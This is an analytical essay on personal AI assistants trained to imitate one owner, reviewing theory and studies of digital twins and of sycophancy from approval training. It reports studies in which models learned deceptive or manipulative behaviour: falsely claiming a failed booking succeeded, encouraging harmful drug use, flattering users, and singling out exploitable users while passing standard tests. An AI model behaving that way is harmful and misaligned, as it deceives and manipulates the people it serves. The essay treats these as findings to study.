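In the betting case, the versions might well disagree the first time the bettor asks for odds after swearing off gambling. The model asks whether to give them, the bettor says yes ten minutes before kick-off, and the model trains on that answer. After a few weeks the versions agree, and the model stops asking. This is how the method is designed to work, since disagreement between versions measures doubt about what the owner would say, not about whether the owner will later be glad of it. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because versions that share a base model and an archive can make the same mistakes.

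Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, and running several versions of the model multiplies the cost, so Gwern advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month. The planned prototype is more modest and would fine-tune a model of under 100 billion parameters on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own text, including more than a million chat messages. The proposal describes this experiment but gives no results, so the case for Guardian Angels still rests on theory and on evidence from other systems.

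### What the theory promises

Gwern places the scheme within cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out in 2016. It describes a game between a human and a machine. In each state s, the human takes an action a_H, the machine takes an action a_R, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The symbol θ stands for what the human cares about. The human knows θ, while the machine starts with only a probability distribution over it. Since they share the reward, the machine does better by learning θ, and it should ask whenever the answer is worth more than the interruption.

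Suppose the machine assigns a 70% probability to the bettor wanting the odds. Finding them is worth 1 if the bettor wants them and −3 if not. Finding them without asking therefore has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, while doing nothing is worth 0. If asking first reduces the value by 0.1 and the machine finds the odds only after a yes, asking has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the machine asks.

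The calculation relies on the answer being right. The game assumes that θ is fixed and that the human knows it, and Gwern likewise treats the owner as an oracle who defines the reward. But the bettor gives one answer on Sunday and the opposite on Wednesday. A designer could treat each answer as noisy evidence about θ, but would then need a theory of when the bettor's answers are mistaken, and the owner's archive doesn't provide one.

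Gwern also relies on DAgger, an imitation learning method that Ross and colleagues published in 2010 to address a weakness of learning only from records. A model that copies an expert's past behaviour will sooner or later make a mistake that puts it in a situation the expert never got into. The records don't show what to do there, so it makes another. If the model errs with probability ε on each step of the expert's usual path, and a bad step adds at most 1 to its loss, its total extra loss over T steps can be as high as T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, that is 25 out of a possible 50.

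Under DAgger, the model acts, the expert says what they would have done in the situations the model reached, and the model trains on those answers too. The extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in those situations and u is the most that one mistake can add to later costs. If u is 2, the same error rate gives an extra cost of about 1 instead of 25. This is an advantage for an assistant that carries out long tasks, and a good reason to prefer a model that also trains on its owner's answers over one trained only on the archive.

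The guarantee comes from a bound on regret, which compares the model's record with the best record it could have had:

regret = Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min Σ ℓᵢ(π), with the minimum over all π in Π

Here πᵢ is the model in round i, ℓᵢ measures its mismatch with the owner's answers in that round, and Π is the set of models that the training could produce. Low average regret means that the model imitates its owner almost as well as any model in Π could. If no model in Π can imitate the owner well, the imitation will be poor even with low regret. The formula counts only mismatches with the owner's answers and doesn't measure the owner's good, so even a model with no regret and a perfect fit would help the bettor place an eighty-first bet.

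The result also isn't guaranteed to hold for language models. The standard proofs need the loss to be convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no dips other than the lowest one, and a language model's loss isn't convex in its weights. DAgger also has the expert label the situations that the model reaches, whereas a Guardian Angel is supposed to ask its owner less and less. Gwern writes that an agent that gets the right answer need never repeat its error. That would be true of a lookup table, but a neural network has to generalise from the answer and may do so badly.

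Imitating one person, with frequent check-ins, is easier than deciding what a superhuman system should value. The theory supports this modest claim fairly well, and Gwern doesn't claim to have solved AI alignment in general.

### Is a copy an ally?

Gwern makes a stronger claim in calling a Guardian Angel trustworthy because it is, "by definition", allied with its principal. Much of the proposal depends on this claim, including the hope that such a model would resist hostile instructions. But a definition can't determine what training will produce. If "Guardian Angel" means a model that shares its owner's values, then the alliance is true by definition, but the owner still has to find out whether their model is a Guardian Angel. If it means any model that has gone through the training steps, then the alliance is a prediction that could be false.

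Gwern says that you could trust a perfect copy of yourself as much as you trust yourself. For many purposes that would be enough, but not for the bettor, who doesn't trust themselves on match nights.

Another objection from readers of the proposal concerns desires that refer to the person who has them. The bettor wants their own rent paid and wants their brother to think well of them. A model that learns to continue sentences beginning "I want" might act as though "I" meant the model, and so protect its own running time or reputation. It might even treat the owner as a rival.

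The best reply is that "I" in the archive always refers to the owner, so a faithful imitation should keep trying to pay the owner's rent. This is reassuring when the model drafts emails, but less so when the input makes clear that the model is a program acting for somebody else, because the archive has no examples of the owner in that position. A trainer could rewrite the archive in the third person, so that it describes what the owner wants. The resulting model would be more like an assistant with excellent notes than a copy of the owner, and so closer to what Gwern hopes to replace, but that seems an acceptable tradeoff for a model with access to a bank account.

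Another objection is that imitation provides no standard for the "higher quality" that a Guardian Angel is supposed to add to what its owner would produce. Making a copy of a person more capable without corrupting its values is a large part of the alignment problem, and the promise of higher quality doesn't address this.

Gwern reasonably answers that much of the improvement comes from extra work rather than better values. A copy could write a hundred drafts where its owner has the patience for one. Suppose the copy scores each draft by how confident it is that the owner would endorse that draft, and the score is true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. The winning draft will score about 3.5 standard deviations above average, and its true quality will be about 1.8 above. Half of the apparent gain is error, but the draft is still much better than a typical one.

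Having the copy pick the best of a hundred drafts works less well if its errors aren't random. If it overrates drafts that flatter the owner's theories, it will pick a flattering one. The owner can catch some of this in essays by reading them. Gwern's target of three pieces in an eight-hour day leaves 160 minutes for each, which is enough for serious checking. But an owner can't check what an agent does before it trades or negotiates while they sleep.

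The bettor also illustrates the objection that people's desires conflict. Gwern replies that the model should ask the owner, and keep asking if it is still unsure. That helps when the owner has a settled view that the model hasn't learned yet. If the owner has no settled view, imitation preserves the conflict, because next-token training teaches the model what the owner says in each context. A good copy of the bettor will agree to the odds on match nights and help block the betting sites on Sundays.

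A better reply draws on two principles that Gwern sets for any Guardian Angel. The Angel shouldn't steer its owner in ways that don't derive from the owner, and it should help them develop their ideals. Reminding the bettor on Wednesday of what they said on Sunday fits both principles. But the model can do this only if somebody has decided that Sunday's statement deserves more weight. This is a choice between making the model a delegate and making it a trustee, and the imitation objective doesn't determine it.

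Imitation may also lead to flattery. One reader who had tried fine-tuning models to match their own behaviour found the results very biased, and concluded that a model that matches a person's desires can't be separated from a sycophantic one. That conclusion is too general, because a faithful copy of a writer who rejects most first drafts will reject them too. The more serious danger is that the copy shares the owner's blind spots, so the owner may mistake its agreement for an independent opinion. Flattery becomes likely when the owner starts accepting and rejecting the copy's work and trains it on those decisions, as Gwern plans to do with answers to readers' questions. The model then learns what its owner approves of, which can differ from what the owner would have written.

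### Scoring a copy against its owner's consistency

These arguments depend on the assumption that a model can imitate a particular person well. Most of the evidence comes from "digital twins", models that predict an individual's answers in surveys and experiments. Scoring them is hard because people don't always give the same answer twice.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured this inconsistency in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys and behavioural experiments. The researchers prompted a model with this material to predict each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, 79.5% of their answers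 matched their earlier ones.

The table compares the models' accuracy with that figure. The third column divides accuracy by 79.5%. The fourth shows how far each method closes the gap between the score from demographic facts alone and the participants' own consistency.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Relative to own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic facts in the prompt | 60.4% | 76% | 0% |
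| Interview in the prompt | 69.4% | 87% | 47% |
| Interview and surveys in the prompt | 72.8% | 92% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 77% |

The third column uses the same kind of measure as the 85% result that made this research famous, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% was agreement relative to people's own consistency, not raw agreement, and that it concerned questionnaires, not whether a copy could pass for someone in front of their family. The ratio also makes weak methods look good. A model given only details such as a person's age, sex and education gets 76% on this scale.

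People's consistency isn't a strict ceiling on how accurately a model can predict their answers, although researchers often use it as one. Suppose someone says yes to a question 80% of the time, more or less at random. Two of their answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, so it predicts the person's answers better than their own previous answers do. A high score may therefore mean that the model gives a fixed answer to questions on which its owner is undecided.

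The revised results are still impressive for attitudes, but much less so for money. Adding interviews and surveys to the prompt improved predictions of personality traits, though Park and colleagues found no improvement for choices in economic games with real payoffs. This is discouraging for the bettor, whose problem is what they do with money.

The model that scored best had been fine-tuned, which gives some support to Gwern's preference for that approach. But its training data came from other participants and included their answers to the test questions. The model learned how people with certain backgrounds and opinions tend to answer, then applied this to someone new, which is different from training a private model on one person's archive.

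### When the questions are new

A personal assistant constantly faces situations that its owner's records don't cover. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins in roughly those conditions. They created each twin by prompting GPT-4.1 with one person's answers from a public dataset of more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article, and gave the twins the same tasks.

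Giving the model hundreds of a person's own answers barely improved its accuracy. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, these twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, and the difference between 0.746 and 0.748 could be chance. Random answers scored 0.629.

The data beyond demographics helped more with telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across participants between people's answers and their twins' answers. It averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.15 for twins given only demographics. Correlation and accuracy can differ because twins can rank people correctly but get the level of their answers wrong. If two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7, and their twins answer 3 and 5, the ranking is correct but each answer is one point too high.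 An owner needs the level to be right, since a correct ranking against strangers is of no use to them.

The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were meant to copy, with average gaps of 0.175 and 0.252 respectively. This fits Gwern's complaint that a chatbot's own personality shows through. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the dataset didn't fix this, and the best results overall still came from the ordinary model with its randomness turned down. Because the fine-tuning used data from many people, this result is also weak evidence about training a model on one person.

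Some of the errors might help an owner. The twins showed more knowledge and better reasoning than their humans, including stronger quantitative intuition. A twin of the bettor that accounted for the bookmaker's margin would be a less accurate copy and possibly a better adviser. But an owner can't count on the errors being helpful. The twins also differed from their humans in ways nobody had asked for, expressing more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm.

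*Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning more directly. The researchers interviewed 92 residents of one urban community for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on local matters, such as parking and who should pay for a new lift. The benchmark used the 60 residents with the clearest answers. Given a resident's life story and some of their other answers, the best of 18 prompted models predicted 49.7% of the remaining answers exactly. A much smaller model fine-tuned with LoRA reached 51.6% at about a sixteenth of the cost.

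Chen and colleagues call that a real but modest gain. All the residents shared one add-on, which also worked on people it wasn't trained on. In one test, the researchers trained it on 30 residents, and it scored 56.2% on the others. They infer that the link between a life story and an attitude is largely common to the whole population, so most of what fine-tuning added was general knowledge of how people like these think. They interviewed each resident only once, so nobody knows how often the residents would have repeated their own answers. The result would be very good if that figure were 60%, but poor if it were 90%.

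Gwern plans to test the prototype on recent comments, which avoids a flaw in some other tests. *AI that represents you can't be neutral* describes giving a model the first half of an autobiography and asking how the autobiographer behaves in the second. Autobiographers usually write both halves late in life, so the first half can reveal what happens in the second. Comments written after the training data ends are a fairer test, but they show only what the owner said next, not what the owner later wished they had said.

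### Copies that vote and bargain

In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, Hall, Fleming and Mayhew (2026) had a class of thirty Stanford undergraduates build agents to vote for them. The students first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that these votes would later serve as a test. In class, each student then explained their views to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system saved the answers in a file and put the file in the agent's prompt, so the model's weights never changed.

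On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Two agents matched all ten votes. Hall and colleagues put the odds of that at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents had voted at random. It is fairer to assume that each agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, in which case two or more of 30 agents would match all ten about once in 40 tries. So the two students may well have found something that worked, but ten votes each are too few to be confident.

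Both had made the agent work on hard cases. One noticed after about twenty questions that the agent kept returning to topics she had already covered, so she told it to ask ten rapid questions chosen to be difficult for her. The other had the agent argue with his answers. This is close to the targeted questioning that Gwern recommends, and it needed no fine-tuning. Other students found that they had no settled opinion for the agent to learn. Sometimes the agent suggested a principle that felt right to them, and sometimes it seemed to be doing their thinking for them. In those cases a match is poor evidence of fidelity, because the agent may have helped form the view it then represented.

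The following week the agents entered a simulated legislature. Each had 100 tokens to spend on deals over the three most divisive proposals, and the students could watch but not intervene. One agent voted against its student on every issue and gave no clear reason. Another abandoned its student's position on the proposal she cared about most. Many agents paid for votes that were already on their side. One did well by selling its vote on the issue its student cared about least and spending the proceeds on the others, though Hall and colleagues say this may have been luck.

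The interviews had mostly collected positions, but bargaining also depends on how strongly a person holds each position and what they would give up for it. An archive might supply some of this information, since people tend to write more about what matters to them. But the tokens were worth nothing, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model that newer ones have surpassed, so some of the failures may be due more to the model and the game than to delegation.

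On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents debate on behalf of absent users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes in a memory file and uses them to write opinions, without any change to the model's weights. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared opinions that agents wrote from memory with opinions written after an interview on the topic. Opinions in the same debate were more alike when written from memory. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 after an interview, on a scale where 1 means identical. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

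Similar opinions aren't necessarily inaccurate, since users of one website may well agree with each other, and only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews. Still, the base model seems to fill in whatever the notes leave out. The questions asked in an interview can also influence the answers. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys) gives the example of a parent with mixed feelings about banning social media for children under 15. The parent leans towards a ban when asked about children's mental health, but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

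Owners could correct all this, but few do. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through the site's own system, 8 had ever revised one. Low stakes probably explain much of that, but people may also be easily satisfied with an imitation of themselves. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), 12 people helped design agents to represent them in decisions about home energy. Most recognised their own preferences in the result, but the study warns that taking part can act as an "overtrust engine", raising people's trust while hiding systematic errors.

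A Guardian Angel should do better than Habermolt in one respect, because it would bring its questions to the owner instead of waiting for the owner to come back and check. But it would ask only when its versions disagreed. If several versions had all filled a gap from the same base model, as the 36 agents with the same opening phrase seem to have done, they would agree, and the owner would not be asked.

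## Training on the owner's approval

An owner can fill gaps in a model's imitation by rating its answers or choosing between two drafts, as a developer's raters do. This takes less effort than writing, and it lets owners teach the model to write things they can recognise as good but couldn't produce themselves, such as a tactful letter to a landlord. However, the model learns what pleases its owner at the moment of reading, which often includes being told they are right.

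### From choices to a reward

Training needs a number to raise, and a choice between two drafts isn't a number. The usual conversion is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the difference between two rewards determines how often the rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])

Suppose the bettor often asks whether a run of wins shows skill. Some answers say it does, and others explain that a dozen bets are too few to show it. If the bettor picks the agreeing answer 70% of the time, that answer's reward is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

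Training then raises the reward, usually with a penalty for moving the model too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the trained model's probabilities are

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y))

where π₀ is the model before this training and β measures how hard the training pushes. If the model originally agreed with the bettor 30% of the time, it agrees 50% of the time when β is 1, 84% when β is 3 and 97% when β is 5. Hard training can thus turn a moderate preference into a near-certainty.

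Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to work out when training on human feedback increases sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when they should be corrected. Sycophancy increases when agreeing answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. The size of the increase also depends on how settled the model's answer was before this training. If the model originally agreed once in a thousand answers, the same reward gap with β at 3 raises that to only about 1.3%. Training on approval is therefore more likely to change a model's advice about a betting system than its answer about the capital of France.

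Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement. They took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. Optimisation can therefore also make a model more honest when the ratings favour correction.

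### One rater instead of many

A developer's reward model combines the choices of many people, so their individual quirks tend to cancel out. This is a drawback for an owner, whose quirks include the tastes they want the model to learn. For example, other people's choices can't show whether the bettor prefers match reports of two lines or twenty.

When an owner holds a mistaken belief, however, the owner's ratings can train a model to agree with it, while a crowd's ratings would train the model to correct it. Suppose people who believe in winning streaks pick the answer that agrees with that belief 80% of the time, and everyone else picks it 20% of the time. If one rater in ten believes in streaks, the crowd picks agreement 26% of the time, and the agreeing answer's reward is 1.05 lower than the correction's. If the bettor, who believes in streaks, is the only rater, the agreeing answer's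 reward is 1.39 higher.

A single rater can also be better than a crowd. A nurse who rates answers about wound care will reject mistakes that most people would miss. But relying on one owner's ratings hurts on subjects where the owner knows less than a typical rater, and owners can't always tell which subjects those are.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophantic models when the person who writes the prompts also rates the answers, because raters tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. They didn't test this. If they are right, owner tuning is the worst case for sycophancy, since the owner normally both writes the prompts and rates the answers.

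A large pool of raters offers another protection, as *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes. A model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so training can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. An owner-tuned model has a lot of information about its only rater. Williams and colleagues expect a separate add-on for each user to worsen the manipulation they studied, though this too is a prediction.

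The number of ratings also matters. If an owner makes 100 choices and truly prefers one kind of response 70% of the time, the estimate of that preference could easily be off by nine percentage points in either direction. Ratings from a single evening when the owner is in a bad mood can therefore noticeably affect the reward.

### How much people's choices favour agreement

Agreeing with a true claim isn't sycophantic, so a fair measure of sycophancy must account for whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did this for three possible sources of sycophancy in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study. An AI judge assessed the user's claim and rated the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It recorded inappropriate agreement when the answer failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. The judge matched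 the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test answers.

| Possible source | What the researchers changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human choices | Nothing, as they graded choices that people had already made | Preferred answers were more agreeable by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points in three datasets |
| Grading rubrics | The weights of one small model | Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than under opposite rubrics |
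| User profiles | The input to 14 models | Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points |

The points in the first row are the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the shares were 35.5% and 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie.

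People often preferred agreement when the user was right. For valid factual claims, they favoured the more agreeable answer by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. This is evidence that people don't reward flattery indiscriminately, though some worrying cases don't show up in the averages. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

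The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but it only weakly supports it, because HH-RLHF's workers also judged answers as if they were the user, and their gap on the same kind of claim was only 3.4 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of these choices, so the figures don't show how such training would affect a model.

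An owner can write down what they value and have another model grade answers instead of rating them personally. To test this approach, the researchers picked 20 appealing values, including supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each value and another for its opposite. Although their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, the rubric for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position and rewarded those that "validate their views".

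They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, for 1,000 steps under each rubric. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the rubrics that emphasised a value, 37.89% with a neutral rubric and 36.93% with the opposite rubrics. Compared with the neutral rubric, emphasising a value raised agreement by only about two points, and the opposite rubrics lowered it by about one. The gap between the value rubrics and their opposites grew from 1.66 points at step 500 to 2.95 at step 1,000, and was still growing when training stopped.

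Of the three results, only this one involved changing the model's weights. It is probably close to a worst case for such a short run, because the researchers chose values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 values picked at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. A kindly worded rubric can cause the problem, but an owner who reads it before training has a good chance of spotting a line that rewards validation.

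### Personal details in the input

For the third result, the researchers didn't change the weights. They wrote messages for 953 fictional people, designing each message to tempt a model into agreeing. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Another person's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.45 points. The increase therefore seems to depend on relevant personal information, not just on more text.

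All 14 models agreed more when given the profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile's position also mattered. When 32,000 tokens of science conversation separated it from the message, the agreement rate was only 2.42 points higher than with no context.

The rubric experiment used one very small model and compared opposites, while the profile experiment used much larger models and compared a profile with no profile, so the results do not show that profiles are more than twice as harmful as training. No experiment in the study put the same person's information into the weights of one copy of a model and the input of another.

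Evidence from real conversations is similar but less consistent. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversation or a short memory profile made from it, and asked for advice on personal dilemmas. An AI judge assessed whether the advice was too agreeable.

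With the memory profile, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with the profile but showed a 25% increase with the full conversation. It also became more agreeable after synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the student. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change with either kind of personal context, so the effect isn't inevitable. The students rated how well political explanations reflected their views, but they weren't asked whether they were later glad of the advice.

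Sycophancy is one form of a wider problem that *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls over-personalisation. A model with a memory may also bring up personal details irrelevant to the question, such as the owner's football team when they ask how to boil an egg, or keep returning to the same details.

Hu and colleagues tested six models on 1,700 questions about 20 users, with and without four memory systems. Adding a memory system lowered scores by between 26% and 61%. Part of this drop is unsurprising, because a model without a memory system can't bring up irrelevant memories. The test of whether models resisted users' factual errors is a better comparison. GPT-4o-mini's score on it fell from 81 out of 100 to 39 with simple retrieval.

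The memory systems retrieved entries even when none were relevant, and the models then gave this text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly and often made useful personalisation worse. These findings are all about context. An add-on doesn't retrieve entries, so its owner has none to filter.

### Warm answers and neutral data

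Owners may also make a model more sycophantic without rewarding agreement. For example, many people would choose the kinder of two drafts and could reasonably expect that choice to affect only the model's tone.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested that expectation by fine-tuning five models, including GPT-4o. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from public conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' answers to be warmer while keeping the content the same. Training on these answers raised the models' error rates on four tests of facts and medical knowledge by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12 when they also expressed emotion.

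*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the work, gives an example. When asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warmer model might describe coughing as an interesting response.

Weaker abilities don't explain the results. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Training on the same conversations in a cold style changed errors by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. A written instruction to be warm also increased errors, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

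The study is a good warning for owners who want a friend as well as an assistant. But it used strangers' conversations and deliberately warm answers, so training on a few hundred ratings from an owner who mildly prefers politeness may have a much smaller effect.

Reading the training examples may not reveal the danger either. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a common method that works without a separate reward model. It changes the model's weights directly to make the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. During training on about 260,000 pairs, the rate at which OLMo-3-7B, an open model, abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back rose from 12% to 32%.

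The pairs contained no clear examples of this behaviour. When exactly one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer only about a tenth of the time, so the choices mostly penalised false agreement. The behaviour seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. In roughly half the pairs, a large model wrote the chosen answer and a tiny one wrote the rejected answer, and the large model gave way under pressure 22.5 times as often. Training on the difference between their answers passed on this habit along with the large model's better writing.

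A model trained on only these pairs gave way 35% of the time. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reduced that to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples from the full set made little difference.

Matching the full effect took at least 75,000 pairs, which is somewhat reassuring for owners. Someone who compares a few hundred drafts from the same model provides far less data, with less contrast between the good and bad examples. The risk is greater for an owner who adds a large public dataset to their own ratings, or who has a stronger model write all the good examples.

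### Training on users' reactions

In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a user asked for help booking a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to react badly to news of the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, the user wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use, and the model learned to provide it.

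The researchers then changed that second scenario so that only 2% of the users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from their descriptions, gave them that encouragement and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Adding safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove bad conversations helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the trained model switched from lying to discouraging users from booking at all, which was harder to notice. For instance, it asked if they really wanted to travel in such weather.

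With a single owner, such as the bettor, the equivalent of the vulnerable 2% might be match nights. A model that had learned to indulge the bettor only on those nights would seem sensible whenever they were calm enough to check it. The experiment didn't test this, and the researchers had designed its simulated users to be exploitable.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) trained two small Llama models for immediate user satisfaction and measured how often they made positive claims that the facts didn't support. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it was unfavourable.

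*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder experiment that Meta ran on real people. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a message, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to change the weights of a large Llama model. They then compared versions of the model on at least a million live prompts each.

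The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts, or about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Its helpfulness score, which came from another reward model, fell by 16%, as the multitask theory would predict. A version with a third of the weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by only 4%.

The model also learned to say goodbye too often. People tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version used the word about four times as often as the original, sometimes saying goodbye in every message to someone who was still talking.

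Han and colleagues report no manipulation like that in the simulations. Their training kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety and pooled the reactions of a great many people. An owner who trains only on their own ratings has neither safeguard. They will probably notice a model that keeps saying goodbye, a pattern Meta had to look for in its data, but flattery is much harder to notice.

### Approving of bad advice

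The best evidence suggests that people rate flattering answers more highly, so their ratings don't correct for all this. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. One endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other less often.

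People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced afterwards that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If they had been owners training a model on their ratings, the training would have favoured the chatbot that made them less willing to repair the relationship.

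Neither chatbot had been trained on the person using it, and the researchers measured intentions immediately after the conversation, without asking weeks later whether people were glad of the advice or had lost a friend over it. Some participants may also have been right about their conflict, in which case not apologising did them no harm. A companion experiment avoids that difficulty by using invented users in dilemmas where online readers had judged the user to be in the wrong. Its 804 participants answered from the user's point of view. They showed larger effects on both judgement and willingness to repair, and again rated the sycophantic answers higher.

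A well-known commercial example of this pattern is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and then withdrew for being too sycophantic. In an account cited by Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI blamed the change on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in post-training. The update changed the weights of a model that everyone shared, so many people could see the same flattery and discuss it with each other. The owner of a private model has no other users to compare experiences with, and may think that the model has got better at understanding them.

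### Asking to be challenged

One could fairly reply that adults can ask for criticism if they want it, and that a model that argued about everything would be useless. In Meta's data, agreement is often the right answer, and an owner who asks for the bad news first gives the model information about their own preferences that no crowd of raters could provide.

Such signals do seem to matter. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested models without any personal context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14.0% of those whose writers seemed open to it. After a long conversation that matched the user, the figures were 34.3% and 16.8%, so most of the difference remained. But the open and closed messages also differed in other ways, and seeming open to disagreement in one message isn't the same as giving a standing instruction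 to challenge. The models also hadn't been trained on the user.

Keeping such a request in force is harder. If the bettor writes "tell me when I'm fooling myself" on Sunday, then on Wednesday gives a poor rating to an answer that does so, the next round of training weakens the behaviour they asked for. The findings on chatbot ratings suggest this will happen fairly often unless the owner waits for a calmer day to judge the answer.

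Even a bettor who rejects obvious flattery can end up with a model that agrees with them more often. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the bettor and half agree, and one agreeing answer in ten is so fawning that the bettor rejects it 98% of the time. The other nine are polite, and the bettor prefers them to a correction 60% of the time. With β at 3, training raises agreement overall from 50% to 75%, but because it almost eliminates the fawning answers, the bettor might well conclude that the model had stopped flattering them.

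Changing the reward is more promising. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for answers that endorse a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the winning-streak example the penalty is 0.85, which exactly cancels the bettor's preference. They didn't test it, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

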